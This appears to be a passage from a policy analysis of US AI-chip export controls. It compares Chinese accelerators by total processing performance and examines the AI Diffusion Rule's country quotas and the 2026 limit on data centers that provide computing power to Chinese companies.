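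Biren's BR100 has the highest TPP of any chip in the table below. The company announced it in 2022 with a 16-bit speed of 1,024 trillion operations a second and two dies totaling 1,074 square millimeters. Its TPP would be 16,384, slightly above the H200's. But TSMC, which was to make the chip, reportedly suspended work for Biren after the October 2022 controls, so the BR100 is weak evidence of what Chinese buyers can get.

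Moore Threads lists a 16-bit speed of 100 trillion operations a second for its MTT S4000, a data-center card. That gives a TPP of exactly 1,600, the lowest cutoff. The chip would be in the upper category with a die of up to 270 square millimeters, in the notification tier with a die between 270 and 500, and in neither with a larger die. If the true speed were 99.9 trillion, the chip would be in neither at any die size.

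| Chip | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | US category | TPP relative to H20 | TPP relative to H200 | Sources and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 4,480–6,400 | 666 | 6.7–9.6 | License | 1.9–2.7 times | 28–40% | CSET, Tom's Hardware; high |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032–12,800 | About 1,330 | 9.0–9.6 | License | 5.1–5.4 times | 76–81% | *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Epoch AI; high |
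| Ascend 950 series | 6,800–8,752 | About 800 or more | Up to 8.5–10.9 | License | 2.9–3.7 times | 43–55% | Huawei, Epoch AI; high for TPP, medium for area |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | About 4,000 | Unknown | Unknown | License or notification | 1.7 times | 25% | McGuire; low |
| Biren BR100 | 16,384 | 1,074 | 15.3 | License | 6.9 times | 103% | Biren's announcement; medium |
| Moore Threads MTT S4000 | 1,600 | Unknown | Unknown | Uncertain | 0.7 times | 10% | Moore Threads' specifications; medium for TPP |

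Some chips can't be rated from what their makers have said. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (November 2026) reported that in Iluvatar CoreX's own tests, its Tiangai 300 had beaten the H200 on selected metrics. TPP is calculated from a chip's peak speed, so a benchmark result can't be converted into it.

### How ratings go wrong

A chip may ship with different specifications from those in early documents. CSET found that Huawei first listed 50 cores for the 910C and later 24, the same number as on a version of the 910B, and concluded that Huawei had cut the 910C back to the 910B's level. But the paper on the 384-chip system describes two dies with 24 cores each, so the later figure probably covered only one die. Rating the chip on 24 cores gives a TPP of 6,016, which is half the correct value. The early figure of 50 gives about 12,800, which is 6 percent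 too high.

The opposite mistake is to count each die as a whole chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites a CSIS report that refers to logic dies, not chips. Two million dies are enough for two million 910Bs or one million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis later put the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. It estimates that Huawei shipped 805,000 Ascend units in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those units contain about 1.46 million dies, so counting dies as chips would overstate shipments by about 80 percent.

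Nvidia has caused similar confusion by first naming its Rubin system NVL144, after the number of dies, and then renaming it NVL72, after the number of packages. When Xu said that Huawei's planned 8,192-chip system would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's, he was comparing Huawei's packages with Nvidia's dies. The ratio is 114 if we count packages for both.

Counting planned chips as if they were shipping can distort production totals. CNAS averaged two forecasts for 2026, one of which included 100,000 910Ds, and assumed that each would match an H100. The unreleased 910D therefore accounted for about 50,000 of the 390,000 H200-equivalents in its estimate. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's production for the year includes no 910Ds. The chip's design was also uncertain. TrendForce reported that a Huawei patent might describe it as a package of four dies, each about the size of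 the 910B's. If each die had a TPP of 6,016, the 910D's total would be about 24,000, about 50% more than an H100's.

In September 2026 Huawei changed its roadmap, bringing the 960 forward by several quarters and doubling the expected 4-bit speed of one version, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). The original roadmap gives the 960 a TPP of 16,000, about the same as the H200's. The new 4-bit speed raises that version's TPP to about 32,000, but it may be no faster than planned at 8 or 16 bits.

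Journalists sometimes apply a speed ratio to the wrong number format. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports a 4-bit speed of 1,560 trillion operations a second for a card with a 950PR chip, and says Huawei claims this is 2.87 times the H20's speed. But the H20 has no 4-bit mode, and the ratio instead matches the two chips' 16-bit speeds, 425 and 148 trillion, and their TPPs.

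Finally, a high peak speed does not guarantee high performance in use. McGuire cites a finding by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C performs 60 percent as well as the H100, although its TPP is at least 76 percent as high. (He also writes that the H100 is 60 percent better. If the first figure is right, it is 67 percent better.)

The paper on Huawei's 384-chip system gives a more favorable result. Each 910C running DeepSeek's R1 model processed prompts at 90 percent of the speed reported for an H100 and generated text at 89 percent. Huawei helped optimize the software for this test, and the H100 figures came from another group's tests under somewhat different conditions. The 910C's memory bandwidth is also nearly as high as the H100's, which helps it generate text. The ratio of the two chips' TPP falls between this result and the earlier, less favorable one, but doesn't accurately predict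 either.

### The dispute over how far behind Huawei is

McGuire argues that Huawei is far behind and falling further behind. In December 2025 he calculated that Nvidia's best chips had about five times the TPP of Huawei's and would have 17 times as much by the second half of 2027. In September 2026 Epoch AI similarly estimated the current gap at about seven times, using 4-bit speeds, and expected 17.5 times in 2027. These ratios fully count the speed of Nvidia's 4-bit mode. At 16 bits, a Blackwell Ultra chip is about 4.6 times as fast as the fastest Ascend 950, so the gap is smaller for developers who do not calculate in 4 bits.

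Those who think Huawei is more competitive point to its large systems. In 2025 SemiAnalysis called Huawei's chips a generation behind but its method of linking them arguably a generation ahead. Huawei's 384-chip system has nearly twice the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, because it has five times as many chips, each a third as fast. It also takes up 16 racks instead of one. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of these systems, up from about 300 a year earlier.

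Xu went further and said that the planned system of 8,192 950DTs would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system. But his own numbers support McGuire on individual chips. If Huawei needs 114 times as many packages to get 6.7 times the computing power, each Rubin package has about as much computing power as 17 of Huawei's. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares the systems by floor space: Huawei needs 160 cabinets for slightly less 4-bit speed than Nvidia gets from five.

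Huawei's current product page lists the system in smaller sizes than the roadmap does, with 64 or 1,024 chips. The larger version has a listed 8-bit speed of about 1 quintillion operations a second, which by Xu's ratio is slightly less than that of one Rubin system of 72 packages. A bigger system may also be harder to use efficiently. According to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot connect each of thousands of chips to all the others at full speed, so distant chips may have to share congested links. Huawei has not published measurements that would show how much this reduces efficiency.

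Software is the least settled part of the dispute. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's and reports that DeepSeek gave up training its R2 model on Ascend chips, even though Huawei's engineers were there to help. A month after Epoch AI wrote this, and after DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, Shan and Patel (2026) called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed" in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027.

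The strongest recent claim for Huawei's chips comes from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, which says its M4 model generates 1,589 tokens a second per Ascend 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300 (Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals*). The GB300 has about seven to nine times the 950DT's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth, which matters more for this task. The test also compares different models, so M4's design may explain part of the result. Software can make a large difference too. Epoch AI cites tests in which a GB300 produced 1,920 tokens a second with one program and 9,228 with another. MiniMax's result shows that a 950DT can run a suitable model well, but not that it is equal to a GB300.

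The evidence on total output is much clearer. McGuire's high scenario assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, which would still give it only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 4 percent in the second. SemiAnalysis's count of 805,000 units suggests that the 2025 assumption was about right. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia, equivalent to 880,000 and 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts this gap in computing power at roughly 25 times.

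Even 880,000 may be slightly high. The calculation gives Epoch AI's total if every 950 reaches the roadmap's 8-bit speed of 1,000 trillion operations a second. At the 804 trillion that Huawei lists for its air-cooled server, the total would be about 775,000.

Linking chips into larger systems lets one customer run a larger job, but it does not increase China's supply of chips. The main shortage is in high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026, and that the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower memory. Huawei has put off a full international launch of its AI chips because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

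The January 2026 cap on H200 exports is more than twice what all Chinese factories make if CNAS's estimate of output is right, but about equal to a year of Huawei's production if Epoch AI's is closer to the truth. Even then, exports at the cap would roughly double China's new supply.

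## Country quotas counted in total processing performance

The 2022 and 2023 rules set thresholds for individual chips, so a buyer in an unrestricted country could order as many chips as it could pay for. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS added limits on the total in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule gave most countries a quota in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of the chips they imported. BIS never enforced the rule and removed most of it in November 2026, but it is still the most detailed attempt to count chip exports in TPP.

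The quotas still relied on the test for single chips, because only chips in the upper category, 3A090.a, counted toward them. A chip's TPP and performance density determined whether it was in that category, and its TPP also determined how much of the quota it used.

### Three groups of countries

The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and Britain, had no quota. Companies based in these countries could import chips there without a license if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips on to companies based elsewhere. BIS kept its presumption of denial for license applications to export chips to China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau.

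Every other country was in the middle group. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this group included Poland and the three Baltic states, which are NATO members and strong supporters of American security policy, along with India, Israel, Singapore and Yemen. Each had the same quota, which came to one H100 for every 28 people in Estonia, with its population of about 1.4 million, and one for roughly every 29,000 people in India.

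How a buyer was classified depended on where its ultimate parent company was headquartered as well as on its own location. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) gives the example of the Swedish carmaker Volvo, which would count as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it.

A buyer in the middle group could get chips in three main ways:

- It could place small orders under a new license exception called Low Processing Performance.
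- Its supplier could apply for a license, which BIS would presumptively approve until the country had used up its quota.
- It could become a "validated end user", a data-center company that BIS had approved in advance, with a much larger limit of its own.

### Why BIS counted TPP

BIS wanted to limit the large clusters of chips that developers need to train the most advanced models. It regarded the number of operations used in training as a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities, and the same rule required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. TPP measures how fast a chip performs such operations, so the total TPP in a country roughly indicates how quickly someone there could train a model of a given size.

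Suppose one developer held a country's whole quota in H100s and ran them at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, about what Meta achieved with Llama. It would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 59 days. With only the chips allowed by one year of small orders, it would need 4.7 years. The small-order limit therefore did what BIS intended, but the country quota still allowed a developer to train a model at BIS's own threshold. BIS said it wanted these countries to be able to develop any model short of the frontier, so the quota would keep them behind the frontier only if leading developers soon used far more than 10²⁶ operations.

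A quota of 50,000 chips would have been simpler, but it would have allowed more computing power every time Nvidia released a faster chip. Fifty thousand Blackwell Ultras have 3.8 times the TPP of 50,000 H100s. A limit in dollars would have had a similar problem, since newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar. A seller could also have fit more chips under the limit by lowering their price and charging more for installation or support.

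### The limits in H100s

Dividing each limit by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives its size in H100-equivalents:

| Limit | Calculation | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small shipment that the exporter must report to BIS in advance | 3,200,000 ÷ 15,824 | 202 |
| Small orders, per buyer and calendar year | 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 | 1,699 |
| Purchases by a company in the top group that require its supplier to send BIS the buyer's certification | 253,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 15,988 |
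| Country quota for 2025 through 2027 | 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 49,924 |
| Largest possible quota for a country whose government gives security assurances | 1,580,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | 99,848 |

Patel and colleagues give the country quota as 49,901 H100s because they start from the chip's 8-bit speed.

The small-order limit applied to the total a buyer received from all suppliers in a year, and the buyer had to purchase directly, not through a distributor. These orders did not count toward the country quota, so ten unrelated companies that each used the full exception for three years could import 807 million TPP, slightly more than the quota. Patel and colleagues call the exception a loophole because smugglers could keep buying small quantities through shell companies, although they would leave more of a paper trail.

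Approved companies were of two kinds. A "national" validated end user had a separate limit in each country where BIS approved it:

| Period | Limit per company and country (TPP) | Divided by 15,824 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633,000,000 | 40,003 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949,500,000 | 60,004 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266,000,000 | 80,005 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582,500,000 | 100,006 |
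| 2026, first quarter | 1,899,000,000 | 120,008 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690,250,000 | 170,011 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481,500,000 | 220,014 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272,750,000 | 270,017 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064,000,000 | 320,020 |

These are running totals, so a company that had installed 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 could add 20,000 in the second. Several approved companies could operate in one country, and their chips did not count toward its quota. Five such companies could together have had 1.6 million H100-equivalents there by 2027, 32 times the country's quota. The quota therefore limited only buyers without approval, and BIS said it would encourage them to seek approval.

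Patel and colleagues count 19 certification and policy requirements for approval, including one to stop depending on suppliers in arms-embargoed countries for advanced chips and key networking equipment. Four government departments also had to agree.

"Universal" validated end users had to be based in the top group and could build data centers in most of the world under one approval. They could place no more than 25 percent of their total computing power outside the top group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100-equivalents could thus have put 70,000 in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's whole quota.

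### How BIS chose the figures

BIS explained its method only for the national validated end user limits. It estimated the cluster size a developer would need to train the most advanced models over the next three years, and set the limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind that.

BIS evidently calculated these limits in H100s, at 15,825 TPP per chip. Each quarterly limit equals the TPP of a multiple of 10,000 H100s. The small-order limit is the TPP of 1,700 H100s, rounded down slightly so that an order of 1,700 exceeds it. The country quota is very probably the TPP of 50,000 H100s, rounded to the nearest ten million. BIS did not explain why it chose that amount.

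Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of AI supercomputers doubled every nine months. The company limits grow at a similar rate from early 2025 to early 2027, doubling every eight months, but then stay flat for the rest of 2027.

The starting level looks stricter than BIS described. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. If each was roughly equal to an H100, that quarter's limit of 40,000 was a fifth of Colossus's size, which put it about 21 months behind at that growth rate. BIS may have had a smaller cluster in mind, since training a leading model doesn't necessarily require the largest system.

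The country quota did not grow. In March 2025 it equaled about a quarter of Colossus's total processing performance, and if the largest systems kept growing at the same rate, it would equal about 2 percent of the largest system's by the end of 2027. BIS planned to review the figures annually but declined to give any for later years because the industry and its own security needs were changing.

### One country's account

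Suppose a country in the middle group starts with the full 790 million TPP and its buyers place these orders:

| Year | Order | TPP charged | Quota left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8,000 H100s for a research center | 8,000 × 15,824 = 126,592,000 | 663,408,000 |
| 2025 | 4,000 AMD MI300Xs for a cloud company | 4,000 × 20,918 = 83,672,000 | 579,736,000 |
| 2025 | 1,500 H100s for a startup, as a small order | None | 579,736,000 |
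| 2026 | 6,000 Blackwells for the cloud company | 6,000 × 40,000 = 240,000,000 | 339,736,000 |
| 2026 | 5,000 H20s for a bank | None | 339,736,000 |
| 2027 | 5,000 Blackwell Ultras for a telephone company | 5,000 × 60,000 = 300,000,000 | 39,736,000 |

The country has used 95 percent of its quota on 23,000 chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that chips below the control threshold did not count toward quotas, so the H20s use none of it. The remaining quota would cover 662 more Blackwell Ultras, after which BIS would apply a policy of denial until the end of 2027.

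BIS wrote in its introduction to the rule that chips no longer count once they are lost, damaged, relocated or resold, or once they fail. If 1,000 of the research center's H100s then failed, the country should get back 15,824,000 TPP, enough for another 264 Blackwell Ultras. But the binding text tells BIS to measure each country's use by adding up the TPP it has licensed, and provides no procedure for subtracting any.

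The country could also raise its quota by as much as 790 million TPP by giving the United States security assurances, or the cloud company could apply for approval. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a newly approved company gets an allocation separate from the country's. It isn't clear whether the 324 million TPP that the cloud company had already imported would move to the new allocation.

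BIS gave two different dates for when the counting began. Its public information page gives January 1, 2025, while the introduction to the rule gives January 13, the rule's effective date. Exporters did not have to comply until May 15, and Patel and colleagues wondered how BIS would learn about shipments made before then.

### Why the same quota buys fewer chips

A country that waited for newer chips would have received fewer of them. The table shows what 790 million TPP buys if a country spends it all on one model:

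| Chip | TPP | Number of chips | Total 16-bit speed (quintillion operations a second) | Total memory bandwidth (million GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 49,924 | 49 | 167 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 49,898 | 49 | 240 |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 19,750 | 49 | 158 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 13,166 | 33 | 105 |

A quota set in TPP is meant to allow fewer chips when each one is faster, and 19,750 Blackwells can do as much 16-bit arithmetic as 49,924 H100s. CSIS calls the falling chip count the "shrinking reality" of the quota and estimates that the quota would allow only about 6,400 chips of the kind available in 2027. That count is a misleading measure of what the country loses. The country falls behind because other countries keep adding computing power and it cannot.

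Blackwell Ultra's faster 4-bit mode makes each chip use 50 percent more quota than a first-generation Blackwell. A country that trains its models at 16 bits would get a third less computing power from its quota by choosing the newer chip. If its models ran well at 4 bits, it would lose nothing, because the two chips provide the same total 4-bit speed for the same quota.

Nvidia could have avoided the problem by selling a version with the 4-bit mode slowed to its usual speed relative to the other modes. That version would have had a TPP of 40,000 and still needed a license, but the same quota would have covered 50% more chips.

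### Is TPP a good unit for a quota?

A unit of account has to treat different products alike, and TPP does this fairly well. BIS could add AMD's chips to Nvidia's or Google's without deciding which was better. Renaming a chip did not change how it was counted. Splitting an H100 into four chips would not have lowered the count either, because the density test would still have covered each chip and the four together would have used the same quota as the original.

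The unit worked less well at the edge of the upper category. If an H100's performance had been split across ten smaller chips, none of it would have counted. Exporters could also send gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 to the middle group of countries without a license, which used no quota. A country could have added a lot of computing power this way, though much of it would have been awkward to use for training.

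The table above shows how little TPP reflects memory. IFP notes that the H100 and H200 use the same logic die, but the H200 has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five stacks of older memory. For nearly the same quota, a country would get 43 percent more memory bandwidth from H200s than from H100s, and more than twice as much as from Blackwell Ultras. A country that mainly wanted to run trained models therefore had good reason to buy the older H200.

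The best defense of using TPP for the quotas is that BIS was worried about training, which depends more on arithmetic. But BIS knew that TPP leaves out memory bandwidth. In the same rule, it told exporters using the NAC notification procedure to report a chip's memory bandwidth, and it said reviewers would check whether this exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second. BIS could also have counted chips with fast memory more heavily against the quotas, but it would have had to decide how to convert bandwidth into TPP, and the right conversion depends on the AI model.

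Networking is harder to include in a quota. Thirteen thousand Blackwell Ultras use the same amount of quota whether they are in one building or spread among 200 universities, although the single cluster can train a much larger model. BIS could have counted chips in a single cluster more heavily, but owners could later bring scattered chips together, and the quota would then be wrong. Ignoring layout is crude, but it is probably the safer choice for a regulator that sees only the sale.

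Patel and colleagues also say that the best sustained speed of an H100 is more than 25 percent below the advertised one. They hoped that quotas would push Nvidia and AMD to publish more realistic speeds, since a higher advertised speed would use up more of a customer's allowance. But BIS defines TPP by the theoretical peak, so publishing a lower speed should not have reduced the amount counted against the allowance.

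The most serious weakness was in tracking chips after the sale. BIS required a purchase order with each license application, which shows what the buyer intends to import but not where the chips are two years later. If BIS gave quota back for chips that had failed or left the country, a dishonest owner could report smuggled chips as broken and order replacements, so the country with the most smuggling would get the most new quota.

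Approved companies had to report their inventories twice a year, which would have made this harder. Legal resale also needed a license or an exception, so BIS would have had some record of it. For ordinary buyers, it would have been safer to give quota back only with proof of destruction. That would have been unfair to some honest owners, but AI chips become outdated quickly and the quota lasted only three years.

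### Objections from companies and governments

Many critics objected to the size of the quotas and who received them, objections that would have applied whatever unit the quotas were counted in. Patel and colleagues calculated, for example, that one cloud company could use up a country's entire allowance by building a cluster of 20,000 GB200s, which would cost about $1 billion.

Malaysia had the most to lose from the quotas. CSIS reports that its data-center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, and at that rate Malaysia's quota of H100s would need only about 75 megawatts. Approved companies could have filled some of the remaining capacity. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had planned to lease much of the new capacity, and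 the rule was partly meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies.

Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected this to exceed the 7 percent limit. An Oracle executive attacked the rule in a series of blog posts. Microsoft, Google and Amazon already had most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries, so the percentage limits affected them little. Patel and colleagues called the result "regulatory capture" by the three companies.

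The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that the rule would create a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries dominates the rest. CSIS thought countries in the middle group might respond by building modest AI industries that depended less on Washington. It also thought these countries had an incentive to publish their models, because the license requirement did not cover published weights.

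The rule would have eased access to chips for some countries in the middle group. Much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a license for any advanced chip since 2023, and buyers there would have gained the small-order exception. The rule was harshest on countries such as Poland and Malaysia, which had previously faced no limits.

### From non-enforcement to formal rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it later. It called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks, reports that BIS also considered the requirements burdensome and objected to giving partner countries "second-tier status".

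The quotas stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office about the announcement, and in May 2026 the office's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluded that the promise not to enforce the quotas was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, so exporters who ignored the quotas were relying on a promise of non-enforcement made in a press release.

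BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster lists two surviving parts, a license exception for companies that develop, make or store chips and a provision extending American authority over foreign-made advanced chips to every destination. BIS did not replace the country quotas, but the rescinding rule used aggregate TPP again, to set a limit of 12 million on the computing power a data center can provide to Chinese companies before its chips need a license.

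## The data-center limit on computing rented to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, American export rules generally allowed a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 to rent one in Malaysia or Japan. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The chip cutoffs therefore restricted Chinese companies' ownership of chips more than their use of them. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), IFP estimates that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. That is more than Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in the whole year.

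The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed part of this gap with an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers a controlled AI chip now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial for sending most of the same chips to China.

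Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself. The license requirement applies to the chips, although a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. BIS can apply the requirement to chips already abroad because its regulations count a change in an item's use as an in-country transfer, even if the item never moves.

### What goes into the count

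The rule covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and the related ".z" products, according to Morrison Foerster. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Chips in the notification tier count toward the limit, so an operator has to include its L40s as well as its H100s. A data center with 10,000 H20s would provide 23.7 million TPP, but it would not need a license under this rule because the H20 is below the cutoffs in 3A090.

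The operator then has to work out how much of this computing power serves Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security counts "direct or indirect access" and computing provided "to or for" such a company, so renting through a reseller or a foreign subsidiary doesn't avoid the limit. Exporters and data-center operators have to investigate who owns their customers.

It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. In describing the rule, BIS refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" in others. Suppose a data center rents 500 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Each gets 7.9 million TPP, but the total is 23.7 million. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to access at a single data center, which suggests adding the customers' TPP together. That is also the safer assumption for an operator, since otherwise a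 data center could serve any number of Chinese companies, each just below the limit.

Because TPP measures speed, the length of the rental should not matter. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week is over the limit during that week, while one that rents 700 for three years never exceeds it. Computing used through shared services is harder to count. If a service uses 10,000 H100s to answer questions for customers around the world and Chinese companies account for 5 percent of the use, their average share is 500 chips. At busy times those companies may use many more, and any of the 10,000 chips might handle their requests.

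BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, because it does not see the same security threat in them. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, which runs TikTok. But chips used to recommend videos can also be used to train language models, and their TPP is the same in both uses, so an operator relying on the exemption needs some other way to know what its customer is running.

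### How many chips fit under 12 million

For the H100, the calculation is 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3, so 758 chips fit and the next one takes the total over the limit. Other chips give very different counts:

| Chip | TPP | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Chips that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4,143.6 | 4,143 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403.8 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 758.3 | 758 |
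| AMD MI300X | 20,918 | 573.7 | 573 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 40,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 60,000 | 200 | 200 |

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Four racks of first-generation Blackwell chips contain 288 chips and have a total TPP of 11.52 million, and a fifth rack would exceed the limit. Two racks of Blackwell Ultra chips have a total TPP of 8.64 million, and a third raises it to 12.96 million.

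The difference comes from Blackwell Ultra's faster 4-bit mode. Rating that chip by its 16-bit speed would give a TPP of 40,000 and lead to the wrong conclusion that four racks were allowed. Even for the H100, the choice of format can decide whether one more chip fits. Its 8-bit datasheet speed gives a TPP of 15,832, so 758 chips would exceed the 12 million limit by 656.

This is a small amount of computing for a commercial data center. 758 H100s would need about 1.1 megawatts if they used as much power per chip as xAI's Colossus.

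### Why 12 million?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its introduction to the rule that the limit is meant to keep the chips out of data centers that would give these companies enough computing power to train or run advanced AI models. This general reason doesn't explain why BIS chose 12 million instead of 5 million or 30 million.

The size of the limit reveals little about how it was chosen. The limits in the AI Diffusion Rule were clearly multiples of an H100's TPP, but 12 million TPP is about 758 H100s, which is not a round number. It equals exactly 300 Blackwells or 200 Blackwell Ultras, but those chips have round TPPs, so many other round limits would also divide evenly by them.

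The limit is low for training. At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A company willing to wait could still train a useful model. The 758 H100s have 37 percent of the TPP of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, so the same training would take about 2.7 times as long if both clusters were equally efficient.

Running a model takes far less computing power than training one. Dylan Patel estimated in 2023 that OpenAI needed on the order of 100 chips to run a copy of GPT-4, so 758 H100s could have run several copies. BIS could have set a higher limit if it mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models abroad, but 12 million is probably too high if it also wanted to stop them from running advanced models there.

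### Linked data centers and splitting

Performance density makes it harder to avoid the rules by splitting a chip, but a customer can still avoid a per-data-center limit by splitting an order among buildings. If an operator rents 700 H100s to Chinese companies in each of five buildings, each building provides 11.1 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they provide 55.4 million.

BIS therefore adds "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that operate over a network as if they were one, sharing resources and workloads and keeping copies of the same data. If the five buildings work this way, the operator is at 4.6 times the limit and its supplier needs a license.

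This should work fairly well against one operator that spreads a large training job over several sites, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and the sites must therefore be connected. It works less well when the customer connects the sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated operators and join them through its own software. None of the operators has networked its building with the others, and each may be unaware of the other contracts. Under the export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, so an operator cannot ignore obvious signs, but it seldom knows who its competitors' customers are.

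Splitting work across sites is easiest when the company is running a finished model. It can put a complete copy of the model at every site and send each user to one site. The copies do not need to communicate, so the company loses very little by keeping them apart.

The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible advice, but it means an honest operator may reduce its count toward the limit by changing its network, without renting out fewer chips.

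Still, splitting chips among data centers cannot preserve Chinese companies' remote access at its present scale. Providing the 1 million H100-equivalents in IFP's estimate would take about 1,300 unlinked data centers with 758 H100s each. Three such data centers would match the total TPP of DeepSeek's V3 cluster. The rule is much better at preventing very large clusters than at keeping one company from renting a few thousand chips.

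BIS could reduce the problem by adding up what each Chinese company rents from all its suppliers, as the Diffusion Rule did for small orders of chips. Operators cannot see one another's contracts, so each would have to report its Chinese customers' rentals to BIS. This would add paperwork, but it would address the splitting of rentals among buildings more directly than a definition based on how the buildings are networked.

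### Changes of use and existing services

A data center can also cross the limit long after it has bought its chips. If a Japanese operator buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, it is providing that company with 12.7 million TPP and needs a license for the change. Morrison Foerster notes that this requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. Operators cannot rely on the usual *de minimis* exemption, which frees foreign-made products with only a small share of American content from US export controls.

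Data centers that were already over the limit when the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to stay over it. The bureau warns that those without one will "face future export restrictions". Most data centers need replacement chips and want newer models, though an operator that never needed another American chip might be willing to take that risk.

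In the rule, BIS also comments on the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014 have good reason to object if BIS now treats those arrangements as violations.

Shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period if they meet certain conditions. AIAIAI.FYI gives the deadline as December 21, 2026.

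### The five added countries

The same rule requires a license to send controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This requirement has no minimum aggregate TPP, so it can apply to a single H100. BIS says the five countries have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

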